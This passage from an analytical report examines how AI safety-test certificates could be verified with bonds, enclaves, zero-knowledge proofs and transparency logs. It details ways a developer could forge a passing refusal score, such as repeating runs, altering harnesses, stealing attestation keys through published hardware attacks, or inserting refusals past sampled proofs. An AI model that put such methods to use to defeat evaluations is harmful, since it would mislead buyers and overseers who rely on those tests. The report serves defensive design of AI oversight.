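Arbitrum had this problem with Nova, a smaller chain that held about $46 million when Arbitrum One held about $17 billion. Bonds large enough to prevent attacks would have been a significant share of Nova's total value, and smaller bonds would have made attacks cheap. Arbitrum recommended that Nova keep its approved list of validators instead. Arbitrum One lets supporters pool their money to post a bond. Backers of a small developer could do the same, but they would be foolish to risk $9,000,000 without testing the agent first. If they did test it, the developer would in effect have paid for an outside test.

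### Harm far larger than the bond

The formulas so far include the company's gain but not the harm to its customers. A bond can make forgery unprofitable and still be far too small to compensate them. If a bad agent could cost its customers $50 million, and one certificate in 500 is false and survives, customers have an average of $100,000 at risk per certificate. Doubling the bond to pay for compensation would lead challengers to check less often, raising that average to about $133,000 unless the reward rose too.

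In a rollup, a thief gains the money that users lose. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* puts the value in the three leading rollups at more than $30 billion in February 2025. Arbitrum's main bond is 3,600 ether, or about $9.2 million at the price Arbitrum used in 2024. By Landis's condition, a thief who could take the $3.4 billion then in Arbitrum One would be deterred only if the chance of exposure were above 99.7%. The bond alone therefore does little to deter theft, and users' safety depends on somebody checking almost every claim.

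### Paying people to check

The direct answer to the verifier's dilemma is to pay for checks that find nothing wrong. Yao and colleagues do this in TAO, where users' fees pay for the random audits. If the scheme audits a share φ of results, volunteers challenge a share φ′, and rounding tolerances hide a share ε of cheats, the chance of detection is

d = (φ + φ′)(1 − ε).

With ε at 0.1%, a combined rate of 5% catches 4.995% of cheats. Yao and colleagues treat 5% as a reasonable target because the cheating they consider saves only computing costs. A provider that replaces a $200 run with a $20 one saves $180, so a penalty of about $3,600 makes the swap unprofitable. The office-agent company gains $1,000,000 by cheating, so deterring it at the same detection rate would take a $19 million bond.

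A higher audit rate works much better. With a $1,000,000 bond, auditing a little over half of all certificates deters the company from forging and costs about $1,000 per certificate. Auditing only 30% may achieve little, because the company would still want to forge unless volunteers checked another 20%, and volunteers do that only while some forgery remains. Yao and colleagues treat the volunteers' rate as fixed, but volunteers would probably check less as audits increased.

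Mamageishvili and Felten propose paying the checkers. In their *attention challenges*, each checker combines the result of the calculation with a secret, hashes it, and has to respond if the hash falls below a threshold. Checkers can't tell whether they have to respond without doing the calculation. They get paid for a correct response and lose a deposit if they miss a required one. *Looking for Attention* (2025) finds that a validator has reason to stay on duty only if monitoring costs less than the penalty for missing a test multiplied by the chance of facing one. If one of ten checkers faces a test on each certificate, the penalty for the office agent has to exceed $20,000.

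Anchuri and colleagues point out that one operator can do the calculation once and collect rewards under many names. If running the check costs c and each extra name costs d, a reward that doesn't fall as names are added can support at most 1 + 2d ÷ c independent operators with one name each. They measured the costs on Arbitrum One and got a limit of two. Making each name do more work raised the limit to 29, and a reward that shrinks beyond a target number of names raised it to 30. If an extra name cost $10 in the office-agent scheme, the limit would be one checker. Attention challenges also need a result that honest checkers can reproduce exactly, and language models often don't produce one.

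*Planted errors* ensure that checkers always have something to find. According to *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022), TrueBit forces participants to post a wrong result occasionally. For the office agent, the coordinator would have to plant a false certificate slightly more often than once in 250, and pay $500,000 whenever a challenger found one. Landis warns that checkers may learn who plants the errors and check only those parties. The coordinator would also have to invent convincing companies and agents, and warn real customers away in time.

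All three repairs cost about the same. An audit costs $2,000. Mamageishvili and Felten calculate that attention challenges must pay each checker, on average, at least the cost of checking, which is also $2,000. Planting one error in every 250 certificates, at $500,000 per error, comes to $2,000 per certificate. For that price, the scheme could audit every certificate before anyone relied on it. It would then hardly need a bond, provided that the auditors do the work, which depends on who chooses and pays them. Landis reaches a similar conclusion for rollups, finding that random checks save little compared with checking every time when an attacker's gain is much larger than the stake.

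### How often anyone has challenged a live system

Public counts of real disputes are hard to find. Landis, Lee, and Mamageishvili and Felten argue from models and don't count actual challenges. The disputes in Yao and colleagues' study took place on a test network, after the researchers had inserted errors.

For years the large rollups also gave challengers little to do. Landis wrote in 2023 that the verifier's dilemma was not yet a practical problem, because the rollups didn't let outsiders post results. Arbitrum allowed only approved parties to do so until it introduced its current protocol, which opened the role to everyone, according to The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD on mainnet for permissionless validation*. Arbitrum acknowledges the verifier's dilemma in its documentation and says that the protocol pays validators nothing for checking.

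Even a long record without disputes would be weak evidence that bonds deter forgery. In Mamageishvili and Felten's example with 12 checkers, about five claims in a million are false. Arbitrum's proposers post roughly one claim an hour, so at that rate a false one would appear about once in 20 years. A few years without disputes would look the same whether or not the checkers were doing their job. The coordinator of a certificate scheme could learn more by also recording checks that found nothing wrong, since these show how often claims are checked.

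## How trusted hardware attests a test run

A challenge bond protects buyers only if somebody repeats the test. Trusted hardware produces evidence during the original run, so a buyer can check a certificate without the weights or the 500 requests. The developer runs the test in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), or *enclave*, an isolated part of a processor designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering it. The chip then signs an *attestation*, a statement of which code the enclave is running.

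### From start-up to signed report

Trask and colleagues explain the chip's part in this. For the office agent, the whole procedure would run as follows:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
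2. The company starts an enclave. The chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. The software loads in layers, from the firmware through the operating system to the harness. Each layer hashes the next one before handing over control. Together, these hashes are the enclave's *measurement*.
4. The enclave generates its own pair of keys, and the chip signs a report containing the measurement and the enclave's public key.
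5. The company checks this report, encrypts the weights and system prompt so that only this enclave can decrypt them, and uploads them. Whoever supplies the 500 requests does the same.
6. The harness runs the test inside the enclave and counts the refusals.
7. The enclave hashes the artifact and the test set. The chip signs a final report containing those hashes, the score and the measurement. The enclave then shuts down, and the chip destroys the memory key.

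The report in step 4 must contain the enclave's public key because all messages pass through the operator's machine. Without the key, the operator could forward a genuine report from an enclave and then collect the uploaded files itself.

The measurement covers the software that was loaded, which may change while it runs. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins, where an administrator could change the code after the chip has signed the report. Enclaves therefore need a modified operating system with no keyboard, screen or remote login, and with tight limits on outgoing messages. Trask and colleagues also speculate that if an advanced model tampered with its own harness, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt at once. Their login example suggests that this would happen only if the software keeps measuring itself while it runs.

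### What a verifier checks

A buyer who receives the final report should make four checks:

| Check | How to make it | What the company could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor signature | Follow the certificates from the report back to the chip's manufacturer | Write the report on an ordinary computer |
| Freshness | Look for a random number (a *nonce*) that the verifier chose beforehand | Reuse an old report, perhaps from software with a known fault |
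| Expected measurement | Compare it with the hash of software the verifier trusts | Use a genuine enclave to run a program that just prints "490" |
| Hashes and result | Compare the hashes of the model and test set, and the score, with the certificate | Attach a genuine report to a different model, test or score |

The measurement takes the most work to check. It shows that the enclave loaded a particular piece of software, but not what that software does. To find out, somebody has to read the harness's source code, compile it with a reproducible build and compare the result's hash with the measurement. Not every buyer has to do this, because one honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

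Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the chip's own firmware, because its source is secret. Trask and colleagues accept this, since the same manufacturer's key signs the attestation anyway. They add that a chip can't misreport its firmware version, that verifiers can reject old versions, and that all users of a chip get the same firmware, so an operator can't use it to target one customer.

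A nonce is less useful for a published certificate, because a customer who reads the certificate in March can't have chosen the number for a test run in January. The harness could instead include a number from a public random draw, which would show everyone that the run took place after the draw.

### Which forgeries attestation stops

Researchers have broken some enclaves, but even an intact one stops only some of the forgeries open to the office-agent company:

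| What the company does | Does attestation stop it? |
|---|---|
| Invents the score | Yes, if the chip signs the score |
| Alters the harness | Yes, if the measurement covers the harness and somebody has read its code |
| Tests one version and sells another | Only if the product also runs in an enclave and customers check its reports |
| Trains the agent on the test | Only if the company never sees the requests |
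| Publishes the best of many runs | No, unless a public log records every run |
| Chooses an easy test | No |

Trusted hardware will issue a genuine report even if the test harness scores only the first sentence of each answer. The hash prevents the company from claiming it used a different harness, but a reader still has to notice the scoring rule and object to it.

The company can also repeat the test in the enclave until it passes. Each run is genuine, and the report on the successful run passes all four checks. If the enclave adds 5% to the price, about 50 runs cost $10,500 instead of $10,000. The enclave can't count the attempts because it starts each session with empty memory to prevent leaks between sessions.

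### Logging every run

The count has to be kept outside the enclave, in a *transparency log*, a public list from which nobody can delete an entry unnoticed. The log's operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, the structure also used in bisection disputes, and regularly publishes the hash at the top. Altering an old entry would change that hash. The operator can prove that an entry is in a log of a million by supplying only 20 other hashes. A dishonest operator could show different lists to different people, but readers can detect this by comparing the top hashes they receive.

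The harness should register each run before it sends the agent any request, and wait for a signed receipt. If it logged only the final result, the company could see a score of 473 and block the message to the log, because it controls the enclave's power and network connection. When runs are registered first, buyers can treat a registered run without a result as a failure. They can also discount a single run with 485 refusals if the log shows 50 runs with an average of 475.

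Buyers also have to count runs by company, not by artifact. Otherwise, a company could change one character of the system prompt before every run, and the log would show only one attempt for each hash.

The log can't record practice runs on the company's own computers. If the agent fails at random, practice won't help as long as the harness takes its seed from a public draw held after registration, because the logged run will still have only a 2% chance of passing. But if the agent always fails the same requests, the company can try many slightly different versions on its own machines and take the best one into the enclave. To prevent this, someone else has to supply requests the company has never seen.

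### The three protocols of Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme of this kind for AI safety tests and a prototype of it. An auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and data, which the developer never sees. The auditor never sees the model's weights. The scheme has three protocols, each with its own enclave.

The optional *Prepare* protocol makes a large model small enough to test. The enclave quantizes the model, storing each weight with fewer bits. It hashes the full and quantized versions, and the chip signs a report linking the hashes. The developer gets the quantized model back encrypted, and the report goes into a transparency log.

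In the *Attestable Audit* protocol, the developer uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. The enclave runs them in a sandbox so malicious code in either one can't interfere with the rest of the enclave's software. The enclave then publishes a single overall result and a signed report in the log.

The *Inference* protocol lets a user verify that the audited model is answering. A new enclave downloads the earlier reports and includes them in its own attestation. When the developer loads a model, the enclave hashes it and shuts down if the result doesn't match the audited model's hash. The user sends an encrypted prompt and gets back an answer with a signed report containing the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. A user who gets a harmful answer can show the report to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

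This last protocol would prevent the company from certifying a cautious agent and selling a more obliging one. For the office agent, the hash would have to cover the system prompt as well as the weights, since the company edits the prompt every week. The company would also have to serve every customer from an enclave for as long as it sold the product, which costs far more than running a single test in one.

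The paper describes an audit report that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test, but in its pseudocode the chip signs only the hashes, and the enclave publishes the result separately. If a programmer followed the pseudocode exactly, the machine's operator could change 475 refusals to 490 before the result reached the log and attach the genuine report. This is probably a slip, and an implementer could fix it by adding the result to the signed data. Schnabl and colleagues also say that they left out details such as protection against replayed messages, and the protocols don't limit how often a developer repeats an audit.

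*Prepare* is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because its report shows only that one model came from the other, not that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could sell the full model and use *Prepare* to convince others that an audit of the quantized one is a valid approximation, but that audit would not test the model being sold.

### What the prototype cost

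Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) Nitro enclave. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: XSum (summarizing news articles), MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke a toxic answer). For comparison, they repeated the tests on ordinary processors (CPUs) and on a GPU. The enclave and the other CPU machines ran a four-bit quantized version of the model, while the GPU ran the full version.

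| | Enclave, 4 cores | Plain CPU, 4 cores | Plain CPU, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper's introduction and conclusion give the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of the GPU. By the paper's prices, 21.7 is the ratio of the plain CPU to the GPU ($2.61 ÷ $0.12), and the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU ($5.80 ÷ $0.12). Most of the difference comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. The enclave about doubled the CPU price because it needed a larger machine to get the same four working cores.

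At these speeds, 500 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. If the office agent's $200 run became 48 times as expensive, it would cost about $9,700. The company could still afford the 50 or so runs it needs for a lucky pass, because they would cost about $485,000, less than half of what the certificate is worth.

A quantized model is a doubtful stand-in for the full model because it can be less accurate. The enclave's version scored 7.5 points below the full model on MMLU, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to lower precision and a smaller limit on text length. The two versions gave nearly the same number of toxic answers, 12 and 13 out of 500. But the office agent misses its pass mark by only two points, so the company would have to show that quantizing changes its refusal rate by much less than two points.

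AWS both makes the enclave hardware and operates the cloud it runs in. An enclave is most convincing when separate companies do these two jobs, because they would have to collude to cheat. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. But this would put the weights and test data in several enclaves, and a flaw in any one could leak both.

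Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in enclave support would reduce the overhead to about five times the cost of ordinary use, but they did not test any.

### A private test of a private model

Trask and colleagues did use such a GPU, in a pilot they describe as the first of its kind. They tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, acted as the tester. The enclave ran on Google's cloud and combined an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

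Google wanted to keep the weights secret, and the testers wanted to keep the prompts secret so that nobody could train on them. The enclave let both sides do so:

| | Could Google see it? | Could AVERI see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No |
| Code that runs the model | Yes | Only part of it |
| Test prompts | No | Yes |
| The model's answers | No | Yes |

In this scheme, either side can start the enclave, and the side that does gains only the extra power to switch it off. Both sides must approve all code before it runs.

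Secret code could copy the prompts out of the enclave. To prevent this, Trask and colleagues propose letting a developer hide parts of its code only if software in the enclave confirms that those parts call only approved, publicly known functions, none of which can send data out. For instance, a multiplication function from an open-source library is harmless wherever it appears.

In the pilot, nobody could inspect or approve all the code, because rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders can't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system. So Google vouched for the enclave as well as owning the model and running the cloud. AVERI had good reason to think its prompts were safe, but the pilot gives someone who distrusts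 Google much less assurance than the procedure as designed would.

AVERI's staff scored the answers outside the enclave. The attestation can therefore support a claim about which software produced the answers, but readers would have to trust AVERI for the score, which the paper doesn't report. All its authors work for organizations that took part.

Trask and colleagues put the enclave's computing overhead at under 5%. They took that figure from a 2023 post by Apsey and colleagues on the blog of NVIDIA, which makes the GPU, and didn't measure it in the pilot. Five percent would add $10 to the office agent's $200 run, while the fivefold cost that Schnabl and colleagues expect would raise it to $1,000. Neither would deter a company with a million dollars at stake. In Trask and colleagues' experience, legal agreements and code review are now bigger obstacles to such tests than computing.

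A second test in the pilot used private prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute about harmful content in that country. Each new group of participants currently needs its own protocol and has to establish trust again. *Cove*, a framework presented at the ICML conference in 2026, aims to avoid this with reusable attested steps that developers and auditors can combine. It covers confidential benchmarks, answers from a model with an attested capability, and mutual checks between two parties. Its creators published the code and ran the benchmark workflow on Intel's enclaves.

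### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A company can also prove its score with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, use the term *verifiable testing* for using such a proof to show that a reported score comes from the declared test data and a model whose hash the developer has published. The reader has to trust the underlying cryptography, but not a chip manufacturer.

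To build such a proof, the company writes the model's calculation as a large set of equations linking the weights, the intermediate results and the answer. It commits to these numbers so that it can't change them later, and must then show that the equations hold at points it couldn't predict. A single false step would almost certainly make this check fail. The company hides the weights by masking the values it reveals.

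South and colleagues demonstrated this for test scores in 2024. Proving one step of their largest language model, which had only 250,000 parameters, took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, although a reader could check the proof in less than three seconds. A language model needs a separate step for every token, so a test with 100,000 tokens of answers would have taken almost nine years on one machine, though many machines could have shared the work. They also proposed using the same method after sale, so that a customer who doubts an answer could challenge the provider to prove that the certified model gave it.

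Costs have fallen dramatically since then. In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that it tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives these figures:

- The prover handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100.
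- A proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads.
- Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.
- Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary use, or 94 times at the heaviest load.

An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Anthropic's report as summarized in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve, at its speed, would take about nine seconds.

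*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a lower relative cost for models with public weights. Sable proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU for about 6.4 cents, so proofs for 500 requests of that length would cost about $32. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model.

The office agent costs more to run than that. If the whole $200 pays for computing, these methods would cost roughly:

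| Method | Cost compared with an ordinary run | Office agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| GPU enclave, by NVIDIA's figure | Up to 1.05 times | Up to $210 |
| AWS enclave on a CPU | 48 times | $9,700 |
| Sable | 41 to 50 times | $8,200 to $10,000 |
| FlashProve | 72 to 94 times | $14,400 to $18,800 |

The comparison is rough because each ratio has a different baseline. Even $18,800 is less than 2% of the certificate's value, though, and a company could reasonably pay that for one test. Proving every answer the company later gives to customers would be much harder to afford.

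### Proofs about a copy of the model

FlashProve and Sable both prove calculations in whole numbers, because ordinary models use rounded decimals whose results vary between machines. The company therefore has to convert its agent into a whole-number version, and the proof applies only to that version.

The two versions don't always agree. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely token at 86.3% of positions in a sample of text. On two standard tests, the whole-number versions of two other Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals. Those scores are reassuring for most purposes, but Solberg didn't measure refusals, and a difference of that size could decide whether the office agent passes. The company could avoid the problem by selling the whole-number version, if its customers accepted a slightly different product.

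FlashProve has other limits that matter for testing agents. Infobae reports that it handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, which an agent reading a few emails would soon exceed. It also requires the model to choose its words without randomness. According to Solberg, each proof checks only one token by default. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, argues that a proof about a whole-number copy of a model doesn't cover the original, which is the version customers use. If the two versions diverge, an honest provider may be unable to prove a genuine answer. Song's alternative leaves the original model unchanged and proves only a random sample of its calculations, allowing for rounding. This lets a provider use its normal software and, unlike an enclave, doesn't tie it to particular chips. Google's TPUs and Amazon's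 Trainium chips, for example, don't support the GPU enclaves needed for attestation.

Sampling is a poor fit for safety tests, though. With Song's default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song chose this threshold to catch providers who secretly use a cheaper model, which changes nearly all of an answer. A company that wants ten more refusals could type "I can't help with that" at the start of ten answers and let the agent continue, and the agent would probably go on refusing. Lowering the threshold to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation, but in a long answer, those few words might still fall below it.

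None of these proofs prevents a company from publishing only its best run, and they may make doing so cheaper than an enclave would, because a company can prove a run after seeing its score. It could repeat the test on ordinary machines for about $10,000, find the run with 485 refusals and pay for a proof of that run alone. Sable makes this harder by taking the seed for the model's random choices from a number the customer supplies. For a certificate, the transparency log could supply that number when the company registers a run, but buyers would again have to count the registrations.

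## What it costs to forge a hardware attestation

Chipmakers designed enclaves mainly for customers who rent a server and want to keep its administrators out of their data. Under a self-run certificate, the office-agent company may profit from a false report and also own the server, which would leave it free to open the server's case.

Intel and AMD both leave attacks that use direct access to a server's memory hardware out of their products' threat models (the lists of attacks that a product is meant to withstand), according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. Intel says that people who rely on a platform should understand how well it is physically protected. That advice is hard for a buyer to follow, because someone reading a certificate can't inspect the company's server room. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring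 in AI Governance*, sees the same problem in AI treaties, where the audited country would hold the chips. She calls physical key theft "relatively low-hanging fruit" in that setting.

### The published breaks

Researchers have published several attacks on trusted hardware since September 2025. The Hacker News (2025) gives the equipment costs for two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extends WireTap to newer servers. The attack in *Fabricked* (2026), from ETH Zurich, needs no physical access.

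| Break | Access needed | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical | Under $50 | Reads and changes memory that Intel's enclave should protect |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical | About $1,000 | Obtains the key that signs an Intel server's attestations |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical | Under $1,000 | Does the same on newer Intel servers, and defeats NVIDIA's GPU attestation |
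| Fabricked (2026) | Administrator's control of the server | None | Forges AMD attestation reports |

Anyone with a stolen Intel key can sign a report about software that never ran, and Chuang and colleagues could do so on any processor. Without running the test, the company could therefore sign a report stating that the approved harness counted 490 refusals. Chuang and colleagues took their key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, so a buyer who checked the report would have found nothing wrong.

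They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, and ran unprotected GPU work that still passed NVIDIA's check. This matters for AI tests because GPU enclaves are the cheap kind. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted a program's own signing key from inside a protected virtual machine, but not the key that signs AMD's attestations.

The theft is also quick. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* puts WireTap at 45 minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts TEE.fail at about 15 minutes. The $1,000 doesn't include a server or the skill needed, but Chuang and colleagues say hobbyists could manage it. Earlier research put the cost of a comparable set-up at about $170,000.

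The Fabricked attack worked every time the researchers tried it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the flaw at only 5.9 on a ten-point scale. The rating takes into account that an attacker first needs administrator privileges, which are hard for an outsider to get but which a company certifying itself on its own server already has.

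### What the vendors fixed

AMD fixed Fabricked in new firmware for its main server processors, released between 26 November and 15 December 2025, and published its advisory in April 2026. The advisory lists the minimum firmware version buyers should accept in a report, so they can reject reports from unpatched machines. They can't do much about certificates signed on older firmware, because forged ones look the same as genuine ones. Buyers will probably have to raise the minimum version again. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes another way to break the same AMD technology, using the software that manages a server's virtual machines.

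The physical attacks have no such fix. Intel confirms in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, and it has not changed its position on physical attacks. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't repair current processors with an update, and the researchers expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. AMD plans no firmware update against physical attacks either, according to the Ritual engineer's review.

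Blockchain networks that let strangers' computers join with just a valid attestation had the most to lose. The same review found that every network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to do so. None of them still treats a valid attestation as enough to join.

### Many certificates from one key

A company that steals one key can sign any number of certificates until somebody revokes the key. Suppose the equipment, a server and a specialist's time cost the office-agent company $50,000 in all, a guess set deliberately far above the price of the equipment. The table compares this with the cost of repeating the test in an enclave until the agent passes by luck, and with the cost of a $1,000,000 bond if challengers expose half of all forgeries.

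| Certificates forged | Cost of each with a stolen key | Cost of each by repeated runs | Average bond lost on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $10,500 | $500,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $10,500 | $500,000 |
| 20 | $2,500 | $10,500 | $500,000 |
| 50 | $1,000 | $10,500 | $500,000 |

The company edits its system prompt every week, so it could use about 50 certificates a year. If it has to post new money for a bond each time, the fiftieth forgery would cost as much as the first. With a stolen key, almost all the cost comes before the first forgery, so later ones are nearly free. The company could also use the key to sign certificates for other developers.

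For a single certificate, repeating the run is cheaper than stealing a key. But a good scheme prevents this by registering every run in a public log and using requests the company has never seen. With a stolen key, the company can get around both safeguards. It can register one run and sign a passing result for it. It can also forge the report that persuades the tester to send the secret requests, and then read them.

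### Revocation

Intel reports identify the processor that produced them, so buyers who learn that a processor's key was stolen can reject every report carrying its identifier. Exposing one theft could therefore void all 50 certificates, whereas a successful challenge normally costs the company one bond. If each forged certificate had a 5% chance of exposing the theft, the key would last for 20 certificates on average, at a cost of $2,500 each. The company could then buy another server and start again.

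Somebody first has to notice that the key was stolen. A cloud provider whose key was stolen would want to report it, but a company that stole the key from its own server would not. Re-runs could show that the certificate was false, but not that anyone had stolen a key. Investigators might notice one processor signing for more runs than it could have completed, though a careful forger would space the runs out.

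Honest users of the same server would lose their certificates too. Buyers could still trust certificates signed before the theft if they knew when it happened, but probably only the thief knows that.

Intel has procedures for recovering from a compromise. *SGX.fail*, an earlier paper on Intel's SGX enclaves, says that they limit the damage and that AMD's and Arm's equivalents lacked them. They work best when a patch closes the hole. Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025) point out in *Dstack* that an SGX chip's root key can't be changed, so a chip whose root key has leaked stays vulnerable after the patch. The three work for Phala, which sells enclave hosting. Their system moves programs to other machines and replaces the programs' keys, which limits how much private data a thief can read later but doesn't help a buyer who has already relied on a forged certificate.

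### Someone else's machine

The company's staff can't open a server that belongs to a cloud provider. The company would have to bribe someone who works in the data centre to tamper with it, despite the guards, cameras and colleagues who might talk. With $1,000,000 at stake, the company could offer a large bribe, but discovery is much more likely than in its own building. Renting the server is probably the best hardware remedy for a small developer.

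A buyer also needs evidence of where the machine stood. As *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains, an ordinary Intel attestation shows that the processor is genuine, but not who has custody of it. The review compares what the large providers add:

- Amazon's Nitro attestations carry Amazon's own signature.
- Microsoft's Azure signs a statement that the machine is in its cloud.
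- Google provides no such signature for its ordinary Intel and AMD confidential machines, though it does sign for a more restricted service called Confidential Space.
- Smaller hosts such as OVH provide none.

Without a custody statement, an attestation report from a guarded data centre looks the same as one from the company's basement. When the review appeared, Google was reportedly working on a way to link its reports to its machines.

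Two other schemes try to fill the gap. Under Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, whoever operates a server would sign for each processor it controls, and a factory reset would void old endorsements. Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and AMD had announced nothing similar. If the office-agent company operates the server, it would sign for its own processors, so buyers would still have to decide which operators to trust. In Proof of Cloud, human witnesses confirm that a provider holds particular hardware. According to the review, witnesses may not be able to keep up with large numbers of processors.

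A commenter on the review asked whether this meant giving up on enclaves and trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that those companies can provide control of the building, which the chip can't. Relying on them is reasonable for the office agent, since a cloud provider gains little from a customer's false certificate and could lose a lot of business by helping to forge one.

The exchange is much worse when the developer is also a cloud provider, as Google was in the private test of Gemini. Such a developer could rent a competitor's enclave instead, but would then have to upload its weights to the competitor's servers.

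### Attestations from several vendors

A buyer could ask for the same result from enclaves made by different companies, so that a forger would have to break all of them. This works only if the machines have different owners. If the office-agent company owns both an Intel server and an AMD server, it has physical access to both. Even if the buyer also required a third vendor's enclave and each break cost $50,000, the total would be $150,000, or $3,000 per certificate over 50 certificates. But if three unrelated cloud providers run the machines, the company needs an accomplice at each.

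Signatures from two vendors can also depend on a single key. GPU tests often combine an Intel processor with an NVIDIA GPU, but NVIDIA's attestation relies on the protected virtual machine on the processor, so TEE.fail defeated both attestations.

A language model's answers vary between chips, so buyers would also have to accept some difference between the scores, and small forgeries could go undetected within it.

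### Software that nobody can rebuild

The company may not need to break any hardware. It can write a harness that counts ten extra refusals, load it into a genuine enclave and publish the source code of a harness that counts correctly. The chip will correctly report the hash of the altered harness. This takes a few hours of programming and one run at about $210, and it succeeds unless somebody compiles the published code and finds that the hashes differ.

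Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tried to make this comparison for 115 enclave deployments from a public list of SGX software and from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. Of these, 88 lacked public source code, a public reference value to compare with, or both. The researchers could reproduce seven of the remaining 27 from public documentation and three more with the developers' help.

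| Stage | Deployments |
|---|---|
| Examined | 115 |
| Published both source code and a reference value | 27 |
| Compiled without help | 25 |
| Matched the reference value without help | 7 |
| Matched after the developers supplied more information | 3 |

Most of the known causes were mundane. Microsoft's CCF, a framework for confidential applications, matched once its developers revealed the name of the folder they had compiled it in. The builds of two other programs created a new security certificate each time, so their hashes could never match. The SGX version of Secret Network, a blockchain platform, included a signature made with a secret key. The researchers never learned the cause of 11 of the 17 failures because the developers didn't reply.

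None of this suggests cheating, but with so many innocent mismatches around, a dishonest company can blame its compiler and be quite believable.

Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers of SGX software. Only one described reproducibility as a priority, and that developer found that customers lost interest once they learned what checking involved. Another said that companies "know this is a problem, but they don't care about this". The researchers had sent 62 invitations, so the 12 who took part may not be typical.

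The sample may make commercial practice look worse than it is, because it includes 31 academic projects, none of which the researchers could reproduce. They could reproduce ten of the other 84. None of the results concerns safety-test harnesses specifically. The problem also looks fixable, because the researchers reproduced newer AMD versions of both CCF and Secret Network from the public instructions alone. One developer said that an employee had spent five to six weeks making a project reproducible. Even at $5,000 a week, that would cost at most $30,000, or 3% of what the office agent's certificate is worth.

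A hash detects changes only in the data it covers. Gloria Z warns that a measurement has to cover every setting that affects the result, and cites a security audit of WhatsApp's private AI system that found gaps of this kind. For example, if the office agent's harness reads its scoring rule from a settings file that the enclave doesn't hash, the company can change the rule without changing the measurement.

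### Attestable builds

Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, propose compiling the software inside an enclave. The enclave downloads the source code, hashes it and compiles it in a sandbox, and the hardware signs a statement that links the source hash to the finished program. Nobody has to repeat the build to check that link, so it no longer matters that dates and folder names can change the compiled program.

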